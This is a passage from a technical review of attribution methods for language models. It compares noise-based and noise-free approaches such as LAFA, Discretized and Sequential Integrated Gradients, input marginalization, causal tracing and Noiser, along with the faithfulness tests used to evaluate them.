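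NEFTune trains a model with only a small amount of noise. Its highest setting, α = 15, corresponds to a σ of about 0.014 for LLaMA-2-7B and a text of 100 tokens, less than a tenth of the 0.15 that Ding and colleagues used. Noise with a σ of 0.15 would still move the inputs well outside the region the model saw in training.

Even if the noise levels matched, training the model on noise might not improve the attributions. NEFTune trains the model to give the same response whether or not the embeddings are noisy. As with noisy atoms, a model that ignored the noise completely would have SmoothGrad scores of zero. In practice, the model will ignore the noise only partly. Training might remove erratic variation around each word and leave a more informative gradient, or it might flatten the differences that SmoothGrad needs to rank the words.

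Jain and colleagues evaluated answer quality and performance on standard benchmarks, but not attributions, so their results don't show whether training with noise improves smoothed gradients. One could test this directly by training the same model with and without noise, then checking which version's smoothed gradients better predict the effect of replacing one real word with another.

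## Sentiment classification: replacing noise with real words

Researchers have also tried to avoid noisy embeddings altogether, mostly on sentiment classifiers, which label a text as positive or negative. Four of their methods compute attributions at or near real text. The film review "It's also, clearly, great fun." can illustrate them. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) reports a classifier that gives this review a 97.9% probability of being positive. BERT splits the review into ten tokens, counting punctuation. An attribution should show how much the prediction depends on "great" and "fun", and whether the commas matter.

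### Similar reviews instead of noisy copies

The closest substitute for SmoothGrad's noisy copies is a set of similar real texts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Aggregated Feature Attribution on Natural Language Model Understanding*, propose a method (LAFA) with three steps:

1. Search the dataset for texts that the classifier represents similarly in one of its hidden layers. For film reviews, they used at most ten.
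2. Compute the gradient for the review and for each neighbour, and score every token by the sum of its squared derivatives.
3. Raise each token's score if similar tokens score highly in the neighbours.

The final score of a word w is

LAFA(w) = m(w) + λ × (1/M) Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) Σₖ mᵢₖ × s(w, wᵢₖ)

Here m(w) is the word's own gradient score, M is the number of neighbours, and Tᵢ is the length of neighbour i. The k-th token of neighbour i is wᵢₖ, with gradient score mᵢₖ, and s measures how similar two embeddings are. Suppose s is 1 for identical words and 0 otherwise, and "fun" scores 2 and 4 in two ten-token neighbours. The neighbours then contribute (0.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.3. With λ = 0.44, the value Zhang and colleagues chose, the score of "fun" rises by 0.13.

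Zhang and colleagues compared the scores with people's ratings of how strongly each word expresses a sentiment. The average correlation was 0.441 for the plain gradient, 0.484 for SmoothGrad and 0.494 for LAFA. But this version of LAFA used SmoothGrad to compute its gradients, so the real neighbours added only 0.010. On the 100 sentences they used to choose their settings, adding neighbours to plain gradients raised the correlation from 0.457 to 0.458 at most. Noise therefore accounted for most of the improvement over the plain gradient, at least by this measure of plausibility.

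Neighbours helped more in a task where the classifier identifies relations between entities such as people and places. LAFA used plain gradients for this task. On one dataset, it raised the area under the ROC curve for finding the entities from 0.670 to 0.724, while SmoothGrad scored 0.664. On another, it raised the area from 0.949 to 0.958, about the same as SmoothGrad's 0.960.

A neighbour may use a word differently. In "not much fun", the word "fun" may push the classifier in the opposite direction, but squaring removes the sign, so the neighbour still raises the word's score. Zhang and colleagues reduced this risk by using only neighbours from the same sentiment category, and they warn that uninformative neighbours can mislead. Even a good neighbour can make the explanation less faithful. If the classifier relies on "clearly" in other reviews but not in this one, LAFA still raises the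 word's score. Zhang and colleagues argue that using these texts is legitimate because the classifier was trained on the same dataset, but it may still treat a word differently in different reviews.

### A path through the embeddings of other words

Another option is to keep the path of Integrated Gradients (IG) but bend it towards real words. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, object that the straight line from a baseline to "great" can pass far from every word in the vocabulary. Their method, DIG, uses a series of points x¹, x², … from the baseline to the actual input. For each embedding coordinate i, it computes

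DIGᵢ ≈ Σₖ ∂F(xᵏ)/∂xᵢ × (xᵢᵏ⁺¹ − xᵢᵏ)

The path must be monotonic, meaning each coordinate can move in only one direction. If a coordinate is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the word, it can pass through 0.3 and then 0.8, but it can't fall back to 0.3 or rise above 1.

DIG builds the path backwards, from the word towards the baseline. At each step it picks an "anchor" from the current word's nearest neighbours in the vocabulary. It then moves every anchor coordinate that breaks the monotonicity condition to a point 1/m of the way from the current word to the baseline, where m is the number of steps. Sanyal and Ren offer two rules for choosing the anchor. GREEDY picks the neighbour that needs the smallest total correction, and MAXCOUNT picks the one with the most coordinates that already meet the condition.

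A made-up example with three coordinates shows how the rules can disagree. Let the baseline be (0, 0, 0) and "great" be (1, 1, 1), with m = 10, so that any coordinate out of range becomes 0.9:

| Candidate | Embedding | Coordinates in range | After correction | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | (0.7, 0.8, 1.5) | 2 | (0.7, 0.8, 0.9) | 0.60 |
| "fine" | (0.6, 1.1, 1.1) | 1 | (0.6, 0.9, 0.9) | 0.28 |

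MAXCOUNT chooses "good" and GREEDY chooses "fine". In both cases, the corrected point no longer represents a word. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, GREEDY reduced the average distance to the nearest real word from 0.344 to 0.229 on SST-2, a set of short film reviews, so the gradients still come from embeddings that don't represent words, but are closer to ones that do.

Sanyal and Ren tested the explanations using the 20% of words with the highest scores. Comprehensiveness is the fall in predicted probability after removing these words, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall after keeping only these words, so lower is better. Log-odds is the change in log probability after replacing these words with padding, the filler token used to make texts the same length. If "great" and "fun" rank highest in our review, the comprehensiveness test leaves "It's also, clearly," and the sufficiency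 test leaves "great fun".

Sanyal and Ren report that DIG beat IG and three other gradient methods in eight of nine combinations of classifier and dataset. For DistilBERT on SST-2, GREEDY raised comprehensiveness from 0.248 to 0.310. People who compared highlighted sentences also preferred DIG's explanations to IG's.

It is less clear that closeness to similar words explains the improvement. When Sanyal and Ren picked anchors at random from the whole vocabulary, the log-odds score on longer reviews still improved from −0.446 to −0.834, close to the −0.878 of their best rule. They take this as evidence that being near any real word helps, but the correction step may have moved the random anchors a long way. Increasing the number of points on the path from 30 to 300 reduced IG's completeness error from 3.4% to 0.7% but raised DIG's from 4.9% to 11.0%, because extra points make DIG's path longer.

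### Changing one word at a time

DIG also moves every word of the review at once. Even if each point were a real word, the result halfway along the path might be something like "it's too, obviously, good joke". Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, keeps all the other words fixed and moves only the one being scored. For word i and coordinate j, the formula is

SIGᵢⱼ(x) = (xᵢⱼ − x̄ᵢⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x̄ⁱ + α(x − x̄ⁱ))/∂xᵢⱼ dα

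The baseline x̄ⁱ is the whole review with word i replaced by BERT's mask token, and x̄ᵢⱼ is coordinate j of the mask's embedding. For "great", the path runs from "It's also, clearly, ___ fun." to the original review. Enguehard prefers the mask to padding because padding's embedding is untrained and could by chance be close to the embedding of a particular word.

The choice of baseline turned out to matter more than DIG's bent path. These are the comprehensiveness scores on SST-2:

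| Baseline | Method | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | IG | 0.251 | 0.227 | 0.235 |
| | DIG | 0.310 | 0.249 | 0.292 |
| | SIG | 0.466 | 0.398 | 0.393 |
| Mask | IG | 0.445 | 0.405 | 0.345 |
| | DIG | 0.384 | 0.263 | 0.287 |
| | SIG | 0.473 | 0.440 | 0.392 |

DIG beats IG when the baseline is padding but loses to it when the baseline is the mask. Enguehard concludes that this undermines the idea that the gaps between word embeddings are an important problem. SIG does best on SST-2 and barely depends on the baseline, though IG has higher comprehensiveness in two of the nine combinations with the mask.

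A later version of DIG has the same problem with baselines. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) spaces points evenly along the straight line, then chooses a word near each one. The method outperformed IG and DIG on almost every measure, but it used the mask as its baseline, while the paper's IG scores on SST-2 are identical to those Sanyal and Ren obtained with padding. The method's comprehensiveness for DistilBERT was 0.389, lower than the 0.445 Enguehard found for ordinary IG with the mask.

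SIG's advantage has a simple explanation. Only one word changes along each path, so completeness applies to that word alone:

Σⱼ SIGᵢⱼ(x) = F(x) − F(x̄ⁱ)

The left side is the word's score before SIG divides all the scores by a common factor. The right side is the change in output when we mask the word. Apart from numerical error, SIG therefore ranks words just as masking each one and rerunning the classifier would. The gradients at unreal embeddings along the path cancel out. Masking gets these scores for our review in only 11 runs, one for the original and one for each masked token. With Enguehard's 50 points per path, SIG computes 500 gradients to approximate them.

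If either "great" or "fun" is enough for a positive prediction, both words get low scores, as two copies of a DNA motif do. The masked review may also differ from the text the classifier was trained on. BERT's original training included masks, but Kim and colleagues point out that training a classifier for its own task normally does not.

### Averaging over likely replacements

Kim and colleagues avoid the mask by filling the gap with real words. Their method, input marginalization, asks BERT which tokens could appear in the gap and averages the classifier's output over them:

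p(positive | x₋ᵢ) = Σ_w p(w | x₋ᵢ) × p(positive | x₋ᵢ, w)

Here x₋ᵢ is the review without token i. The first factor in the sum is BERT's probability for the replacement w, and the second is the classifier's output with w in place of token i. The attribution is the base-2 log-odds of the original prediction minus that of this average.

For the second comma in our review, Kim and colleagues give the figures for two replacements. If we assume that the original comma has all the remaining probability, the calculation is:

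| Token in the gap | BERT's probability | Classifier's output | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma (original) | 0.989 | 0.979 | 0.9682 |
| "a" | 0.009 | 0.977 | 0.0088 |
| "not" | 0.002 | 0.457 | 0.0009 |
| Average | | | 0.9779 |

The log-odds fall from 5.54 to 5.47, so the comma scores 0.07. When padding replaces the comma, the output drops to 0.890 and the comma scores 2.53. The classifier was probably reacting to the padding, but a reader would conclude that the comma was important. Across 500 explanations, words that people rated as neutral scored 0.053 on average with input marginalization and 0.175 with padding.

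Trying all 30,522 tokens in BERT's vocabulary would be slow. Kim and colleagues keep only those with a probability above 0.00001, which leaves 791 per position on average and gives almost identical scores. The scores depend on BERT as well as the classifier. Training BERT further on film reviews, with the classifier unchanged, reduced the score of "film" in one review from 0.256 to 0.007.

That dependence is the basis of the main objection, which Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, raise. The original word is itself one of the replacements. If BERT gives it probability q, the average output differs from the original by

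(1 − q) × (original output − average output with other words)

Suppose the classifier's output averages 0.10 when other words replace "great". If q is 0.20, input marginalization lowers the output by 0.70 and gives "great" a score of 6.9. If q is 0.98, it lowers the output by only 0.02 and the score is 0.9. The classifier relies on "great" equally in both cases, and the scores differ only because BERT is better at guessing the word in the second case.

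Pham and colleagues found an example in a review that calls a film "a good stepping stone" for its director. BERT gives "stepping" and "stone" each a probability of about 98%, and both words get attribution scores close to zero. The scores stayed near zero even when the researchers randomised the classifier's final layer. Such cases are not rare, since BERT guessed the missing word correctly about 49% to 65% of the time on three datasets.

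Leaving the original word out of the average, as in silico mutagenesis does with DNA letters, would bring back the unreal text that the method is meant to avoid. Any DNA letter gives a valid sequence, but the remaining words may make no sense. In "hot air balloons", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 99.97%, which leaves 0.03% for all the other words combined.

Pham and colleagues also question whether single deleted words need realistic replacements. Deleting one word lowered the classifiers' accuracy by only 1 to 5 percentage points, while deleting about half the words, as LIME does, lowered it by 16 to 26 points. Replacing the words LIME deletes with BERT's suggestions made LIME slightly but consistently better in tests that retrain the classifier, though its explanations didn't match people's choices any better.

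### What remains unreal

Keeping the text real usually takes more computation. The table shows the cost for our ten-token review with the settings that the researchers used, not counting searches for neighbours:

| Method | Unreal inputs that remain | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| LAFA | Noisy embeddings in the sentiment test, none with plain gradients | 275 gradients with noise, 11 without |
| DIG | Corrected embeddings, with every word changed at once | 30 gradients |
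| SIG | A mask in place of the word, plus intermediate points that cancel out | 500 gradients, or 11 runs if we mask each word directly |
| Input marginalization | None if BERT's suggestions fit the review | About 7,900 classifier runs and 10 BERT runs |

Even with plain gradients, LAFA's scores depend on how the classifier behaves at points near real word embeddings that don't correspond to any word. Direct masking and input marginalization avoid this because they don't use derivatives.

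### Tests that delete words

DIG and SIG owe their good results to tests that remove words or replace them with padding, and these tests create unreal text themselves. They also favour attribution methods that remove words in the same way. Pham and colleagues showed this by comparing input marginalization with simply deleting each word. They then removed the top-ranked words in two ways and measured the area under the curve of the classifier's output, where lower is better:

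| Test on SST-2 | Input marginalization | Deleting each word |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the top-ranked words | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| Replace them with BERT's suggestions | 0.492 | 0.507 |

Each method does better on the test that resembles it. Kim and colleagues used only the second test for their main comparison and did not include plain deletion. In a different test, Pham and colleagues removed the top 10% of words from all the reviews and retrained the classifier. Its accuracy fell to 74.6% when deletion ranked the words and 76.2% when input marginalization did, compared with 89.2% when the words were chosen at random. Deletion had therefore found words that were slightly more useful to the classifier. The two methods did not differ significantly when higher percentages of words were removed.

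This bias probably also helps SIG, which ranks words by the effect of masking them, because the tests measure the effect of removing them. SIG may therefore score higher than IG because it predicts the effect of removing words well, not because it is better at finding what the classifier uses in the intact review.

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) examine the unrealistic text that masking creates. If a classifier was not trained on masked text for its task, its output for such text depends partly on its random starting weights, and so do the comprehensiveness scores computed from that output.

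Researchers removed random words in five ways and measured how much accuracy fell. It fell least when a mask token replaced the words or when the network's attention skipped them. On SST-2, setting embeddings to zero lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10 percentage points more than using the mask did. Filling the gaps with likely words often lowered accuracy even further, to more than 10 points below the best method. This doesn't necessarily mean the filled-in text was unfamiliar to the classifiers, because a fluent replacement can also change the review's meaning.

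Hase and colleagues address this by adding to the training data a copy of every example with the same label but most of the words removed at random. Accuracy on intact text fell by only 0.7 percentage points on average, while accuracy on incomplete text improved by up to 22.9 points. In one question-answering dataset, the comprehensiveness of explanations found by random search fell from 55.8 to 31.6. Much of the original score may have come from the classifier's reaction to unfamiliar gaps. However, the extra training also teaches the classifier to give the same answer when words are missing, which would lower comprehensiveness anyway.

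### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Later comparisons have not settled which method is best. Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, compared SIG and IG on a RoBERTa model that measures how strongly a text expresses the pursuit of goals. SIG took 4.66 seconds per short text, compared with 0.45 for IG, and improved comprehensiveness only for texts of up to about ten tokens. They chose IG partly for its speed, although masking each word directly would have removed most of the extra time SIG took. The mask was the worst of their four baselines for IG, contrary to Enguehard's results, so no baseline seems to be best for every classifier.

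For large language models, *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that IG performs poorly because its path from an all-zero baseline passes through inputs far from the model's training data. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) uses no paths or gradients, so its method also works for models whose internals are secret. The method replaces a token with a real one that has a similar embedding, samples several responses to each version of the prompt, and tests whether the responses differ by more than their usual variation. As with LAFA, though, a token with a similar embedding can have a different meaning, so the result depends on which replacement the method picks.

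Tests that delete words remain common. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses them on six language models and warns that results depend on how the test removes tokens. Other papers, such as *Noiser* (2025), use "soft" versions. According to *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025), these tests randomly set some of the numbers in each token's embedding to zero, and the token's attribution determines how many. This is meant to keep inputs closer to normal than deletion does, but an embedding of "great" with half its numbers set to zero still doesn't represent a real word.

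The soft tests can also be unfair because an attribution method that gives many tokens high scores keeps more of the text in a sufficiency test than one that concentrates its scores on a few. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) therefore adjusts the results for how much information each method is expected to lose. This makes the comparison fairer, but the model still receives partly erased embeddings.

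## Factual recall in large language models: how much embedding noise is too much

Given the prompt "LeBron James professionally plays the sport of", a language model should continue with "basketball". Two methods add Gaussian noise to the embeddings in such prompts without averaging gradients. Causal tracing adds enough noise that the model no longer gives the right answer, then searches for the part of the network that can restore it. Noiser limits the noise to a level at which the model still gives the answer, and scores each token by how far the answer's probability falls. Like SmoothGrad, both methods assume that a model's behaviour on noisy embeddings reflects how it handles real text.

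### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find where a model processes a fact. At every layer, a Transformer has one vector per token, called a hidden state. Each layer updates it in two ways. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP transforms each token's vector separately. Causal tracing takes three kinds of run:

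1. In the clean run, the model reads the real prompt, and the software saves every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, the software adds noise to the embeddings of the subject, "LeBron James", and the probability of "basketball" falls.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the software puts back one saved hidden state and lets the later layers continue from there.

The rise in probability from the second run to the third measures how important the restored state is. Repeating the third run for every token and layer produces a map of this importance.

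Meng and colleagues tested the 48-layer model GPT-2 XL on 1,000 facts it could recall. They drew noise ten times per prompt, with three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings. The noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the most effective single state at the subject's last token brought the probability back to 19.5%. The best layer varied between prompts, but on average the effect peaked at layer 15, where restoring one state added 8.7 percentage points. Restoring MLP updates at this token, ten layers at a time, added up to 6.6 points, while doing the same with attention updates added only 1.6. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes the end of the subject's name.

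The result depends on using a lot of noise. When the noise had a standard deviation multiplier of one instead of three, the answer hardly changed, so there was almost nothing to restore. Noise with the same mean and covariance as real embeddings had a smaller effect than the standard noise, but the effect was still large enough to trace.

Noise of three standard deviations moves a token about twice as far as the typical distance between two tokens. But the original token is usually still the nearest one, as it is with weaker noise, so most of the information about LeBron James remains in the input. The model probably fails to recall the answer because it can't use vectors so unlike those it was trained on.

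Researchers still use this noise level. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that send each token through a few specialised subnetworks. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies it to four models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. In all four, restoration worked best at the subject's last token in the early to middle layers and at the answer's position in the upper layers, much as in GPT-2 XL. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one model, but a bias caused by the noise would appear in all of these experiments.

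### Swapping in another real name

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested for such a bias by corrupting the prompt with a different real subject. For example, they changed "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in" and checked which saved states brought back "Paris". They built 145 such pairs for GPT-2 XL and restored the MLP updates of five neighbouring layers at a time.

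The effect had a clear peak near layer 16 with noise, but the peak almost disappeared with real names. It was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many layers Zhang and Nanda restored together. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, real replacements gave the sharper peak. Zhang and Nanda do not claim that the locations found with noise are illusory.

Restoring several layers at once also sharpens the peak, so part of the apparent concentration in the middle layers comes from the grouping. When the embeddings were corrupted with noise, restoring three, five or ten layers together had 1.4 to 1.75 times the summed effect of restoring each layer separately.

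For evidence that noise disrupts the model itself, Zhang and Nanda turned to a task that researchers had already traced through GPT-2 small. In "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the next word should be "Mary". Some of the model's attention heads (separate units within each attention layer) detect that "John" appears twice. Others use this to steer a group of "name movers", which attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Zhang and Nanda either changed the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer, or added noise to it. They averaged the results over 500 prompts and found three signs of disruption:

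- On real prompts, the name movers gave "Mary" an attention weight of 0.58. The replacement preserved this pattern with the names switched, but noise split the attention between "Mary" (0.26) and "John" (0.21).
- Restoring the heads that steer the name movers fully recovered the answer after a replacement, with a score of 1.04, where 1 is complete recovery. After noise, the same repair scored 0.49.
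- One head in the first layer helps the model notice the repeated name. With noise, causal tracing reported that this head harmed the answer.

Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative. The split attention alone is weak evidence, because even a model working normally might attend to both names if it can't identify the repeated one. The failed repair is more convincing. Those heads were enough to restore the answer after a real replacement, so the noise must have done further damage elsewhere. Even with noise, though, causal tracing identified only heads that earlier work had linked to the task, so its results were not meaningless.

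The peak may also be weaker with real names because the original and its replacement have facts in common. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) points out that swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden reveals the components that tell them apart, but not those that recognise either as a political leader. Likewise, the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both landmarks in European capitals. Noise also disrupts the processing of these shared facts, so its higher peak may partly reflect genuine processing that the replacement left intact. The guide still recommends real replacements and warns that the success of Gaussian noise is "highly sensitive to the noise level". Zhang and Nanda also prefer replacements, and would use noise only when no suitable name has the same number of tokens.

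### How Noiser scores tokens

*Noiser* takes up the problem of noise levels directly. It argues that noise small enough to leave the answer unchanged keeps the input in distribution, and uses this idea to score the tokens of a prompt:

1. Run the model on the real prompt and record its answer and the answer's probability.
2. Draw a noise vector **n** whose entries have a standard deviation of 1.
3. For each token in turn, add k × **n** to its embedding and use a ten-step binary search to find the largest k at which the answer stays the same.
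4. Take the smallest of these limits, k_min.
5. Add k_min × **n** to each token in turn, with the others unchanged. The token's score is the fall in the answer's probability.

The final scores average over ten noise vectors. Here are invented numbers for four tokens of the LeBron James prompt:

| Token | Largest k that keeps "basketball" | Fall in probability at k = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| LeBron | 0.03 | 0.30 |
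| James | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| plays | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| sport | 0.05 | 0.15 |

"James" tolerates the least noise, so k_min is 0.02. The last column gives the scores with this noise level applied to every token, which makes them comparable.

The experiments used three tasks and six models with 0.5 to 9 billion weights, two each from the Qwen 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. Known consists of facts collected by Meng and colleagues. In LongRA, the models supply a word related to an earlier one, such as "Tokyo" after "Japan" and "capital", with an irrelevant sentence in between. In WikiBio, they continue Wikipedia-style texts by ten tokens. For Known and LongRA, the researchers kept only prompts that the model answered correctly.

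The table shows average scores for faithfulness over the six models. Each is the logarithm of a method's result divided by that of random attributions, so 0 is no better than random:

| Method | Known | LongRA | WikiBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
| Integrated Gradients (IG) | 0.48 | 2.25 | 1.78 |
| Sequential Integrated Gradients (SIG) | 0.26 | 1.36 | 2.55 |
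| Occlusion | 0.46 | 3.01 | 3.67 |
| Noiser | 1.81 | 5.07 | 5.58 |

Occlusion hides one token at a time and measures the effect on the output. Noiser beat it and eight other methods on every model and task. SIG, which moves only one word at a time, scored below ordinary IG on Known and LongRA, although it had usually done better in sentiment classification. The gap between SIG and occlusion is also surprising, because SIG should rank words in nearly the same order as masking each one does. Numerical error or a different substitute for the hidden token might explain the gap.

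### An unchanged answer does not make the input realistic

The researchers also compared ways of bounding the noise, using the Known facts:

| Noise added to each token | Average faithfulness score |
|---|---|
| Smallest limit of any token (k_min) | 1.81 |
| Scaled to an expected length of 1 | 1.72 |
| Random k | 1.21 |
| The token's own limit | 1.17 |
| Scaled to an expected largest entry of 1 | 1.09 |
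| Largest limit of any token | 1.09 |
| k = 1 | 1.09 |

Limiting the noise clearly helped, and the reason seems to be that the noise was small and equal for all tokens. The table counts against the idea that it helped by preserving the answer. *Noiser* calls k_min the only setting that guarantees an unchanged answer, but noise at each token's own limit also leaves the answer unchanged, by definition, and it scored only 1.17. At its own limit, every sensitive token brings the model close to changing its answer, so important and less important tokens may end up with similar scores. Noise with a fixed length of about 1 involves no check on the answer, and it did better than k_min on both Gemma models (2.79 against 2.18 on the larger one).

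The results also suggest that a model can keep giving the same answer when its input is extremely unrealistic. The search reaches its stated precision of 0.001 in ten halvings if it starts from the range 0 to 1, so no limit can exceed 1. Using the largest limit of any token gave almost exactly the same score as k = 1, so most prompts probably contain a token whose limit is close to 1. In GPT-J, causal tracing needed noise with a standard deviation of only 0.025 to disrupt answers. Embeddings differ in scale between models, but noise 40 times as strong probably overwhelms the original embedding. A model may well still answer "basketball" when the embedding of "the" is almost pure noise, because that word hardly affects the answer.

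The limits also depend on how confident the model is. If "basketball" has a probability of 0.95, it can take a lot of noise to make another word more likely. If "basketball" has 0.31 and "football" has 0.30, a little noise may change the answer. The two prompts would get very different noise levels, although neither level depends on how closely a noisy embedding resembles a real one.

Under the stricter standard in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, an attribution is faithful if its scores predict the effects of a specified set of changes to the input and the model was trained on inputs changed in that way. Ordinary language models aren't trained with embedding noise, so Noiser's scores fail the second condition at any noise strength. They may still show which tokens matter when the noise is small. To check this, one could replace each token with real alternatives and compare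 the average fall in the answer's probability with Noiser's scores. Checking whether attention heads behave normally under the noise, as Zhang and Nanda did, would test the claim about distribution more directly.

### Soft faithfulness metrics

Noiser's high scores come from the "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which alter embeddings too. Zhao and Aletras (2023) designed these tests in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*. If a token has an attribution of 0.8, the comprehensiveness test erases each number in its embedding with a probability of 0.8, and the sufficiency test keeps each number with that probability.

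For text generation, the tests compare the probabilities of all possible next tokens before and after the erasure. They use the Hellinger distance H, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap:

Soft comprehensiveness = H(original, important parts erased) / H(original, everything erased)

Soft sufficiency = 1 − H(original, important parts kept) / H(original, everything erased), or 0 if this is negative

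*Noiser* takes the logarithm of the comprehensiveness and sufficiency results, each relative to random attributions, and adds the two. On the Known facts, nearly all of Noiser's lead comes from comprehensiveness, where it averaged 1.50, compared with 0.68 for IG and 0.19 for occlusion. On sufficiency, Noiser averaged 0.31 and occlusion 0.27, but occlusion did better on five of the six models.

Larger attributions can inflate the results of both tests, because they keep or erase more of the text. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* corrects for this by raising all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that their average equals a fixed target:

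(1/m) × Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

Here sᵢ is the score of token i, m is the number of tokens, and π is the target. With this correction, Grad-ELLM, a new method that combines gradients with attention and adds no noise, did well on comprehensiveness. No method led consistently on sufficiency. Applying the same correction to Noiser would show how much of its lead comes from the size of its scores.

The soft tests are also poor at detecting bad explanations. Zhao and Aletras measured how often each test scored a real attribution above a random one for the same text. Soft comprehensiveness did so 52.9% of the time and soft sufficiency 46.2%. The usual versions, which delete whole tokens, did so only 39.4% and 34.9% of the time. Ties may have lowered these figures, and some of the real attributions may have been no better than random, but a large lead on such tests is still weaker evidence than it looks.

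Zhao and Aletras also tried adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings in proportion to the attributions. This worked less well than erasing numbers from the embeddings, possibly because the results depended on the noise's standard deviation. Pham and colleagues found that attribution methods do better on tests that resemble them, so these tests may favour Noiser, which also looks for tokens whose embeddings are sensitive to disturbance. Even *ReAGent* (2024), which replaces tokens with real alternatives instead of adding noise, relies on the same tests.

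A second test in *Noiser* uses real words instead of altered embeddings. It gives a larger language model the highest-scoring half of the prompt's words and asks it to guess the answer. For "LeBron", "James" and "sport", it should guess "basketball". Occlusion did best, with 51% of guesses correct, followed by Noiser with 45%, LIME with 39%, IG with 20% and SIG with 18%. Occlusion also needed the fewest words to keep the guess correct. This test measures whether the chosen words are informative to another model, so it is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. Still, Noiser no longer has the clear lead it had with altered embeddings.

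### Token attribution without noise in 2026

Researchers have continued to develop alternatives that add no noise. The method in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* compares the probability of the response with its average probability when one token of the prompt is unknown:

Aᵢ = log [ P(r | p) / Σ_w P(r | p with w at position i) × P(w | the rest of p) ]

Here p is the prompt, r is the response, and the sum covers every token w in the vocabulary. This resembles input marginalization, but it doesn't need BERT to suggest replacements. The language model predicts text from left to right, and Bayes' rule turns those predictions into a probability for the missing token:

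P(w | the rest of p) ∝ P(w | the text before) × P(the text after | the text before and w)

Every input now consists of real tokens, but the objection to input marginalization still applies. "James" almost always follows "LeBron", so it would probably score close to zero, however much the model relies on it. In the experiments, tokens with scores near zero were mostly easy to guess from their context. The method also requires running the model once for every token in the vocabulary at each position. The study covered only seven prompts and eight models, all with fewer than two billion weights.

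*Jacobian Scopes* computes gradients at the real prompt and needs only one backward pass. One version, Fisher Scope, has a close connection to noise. If we add tiny random noise to token t and measure the average change in the model's output distribution, the result is proportional to

Σᵢ λᵢ ‖uᵢᵀJₜ‖²

The matrix Jₜ contains the derivatives of the model's final vector with respect to the token's embedding. Each uᵢ is a direction in which that final vector can move, and λᵢ measures how strongly such a move changes the output probabilities. Fisher Scope uses only the direction with the largest λ, so it approximates the effect of infinitely small noise without adding any. The input remains real text, but, as with any gradient, the result may not predict the effect of replacing one word with another.

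The best of the three Scopes significantly outperformed IG and gradient times input in 10 of the 12 combinations of two datasets and six models, and IG did best in one. The margins were often small, such as 1.32 against 1.28 for gradient times input on one task with Llama 3.2-1B. The test zeroed the embeddings of the highest-scoring tokens.

Other methods use more than the gradient at a single point. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik and Bastian, 2026) combines a measure of how tokens influence one another across layers with second derivatives and the change in the output when each token is masked. Pramanik and Bastian report better faithfulness and closer agreement with human annotations than existing methods. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) starts from the vector that represents the correct answer at the model's output and carries it back through the layers to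 the input tokens. The paper tests this method on the Known facts, among other data, by removing tokens and measuring how the prediction changes.

The computation that noise requires also becomes a practical problem with long prompts. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied why models choose a wrong token over a right one on standard benchmarks. Prompts in their longest benchmark, which tests AI agents, averaged 12,374 tokens. Noiser's binary search would need more than 120,000 runs for one such prompt and a single noise vector. Tan and colleagues instead trace the difference between the two tokens' logits back to the prompt without noise, in one backward pass. They could identify a suitable pair of tokens in only 17% to 41% of failures, depending on the benchmark, and the attributions helped explain only some of these.
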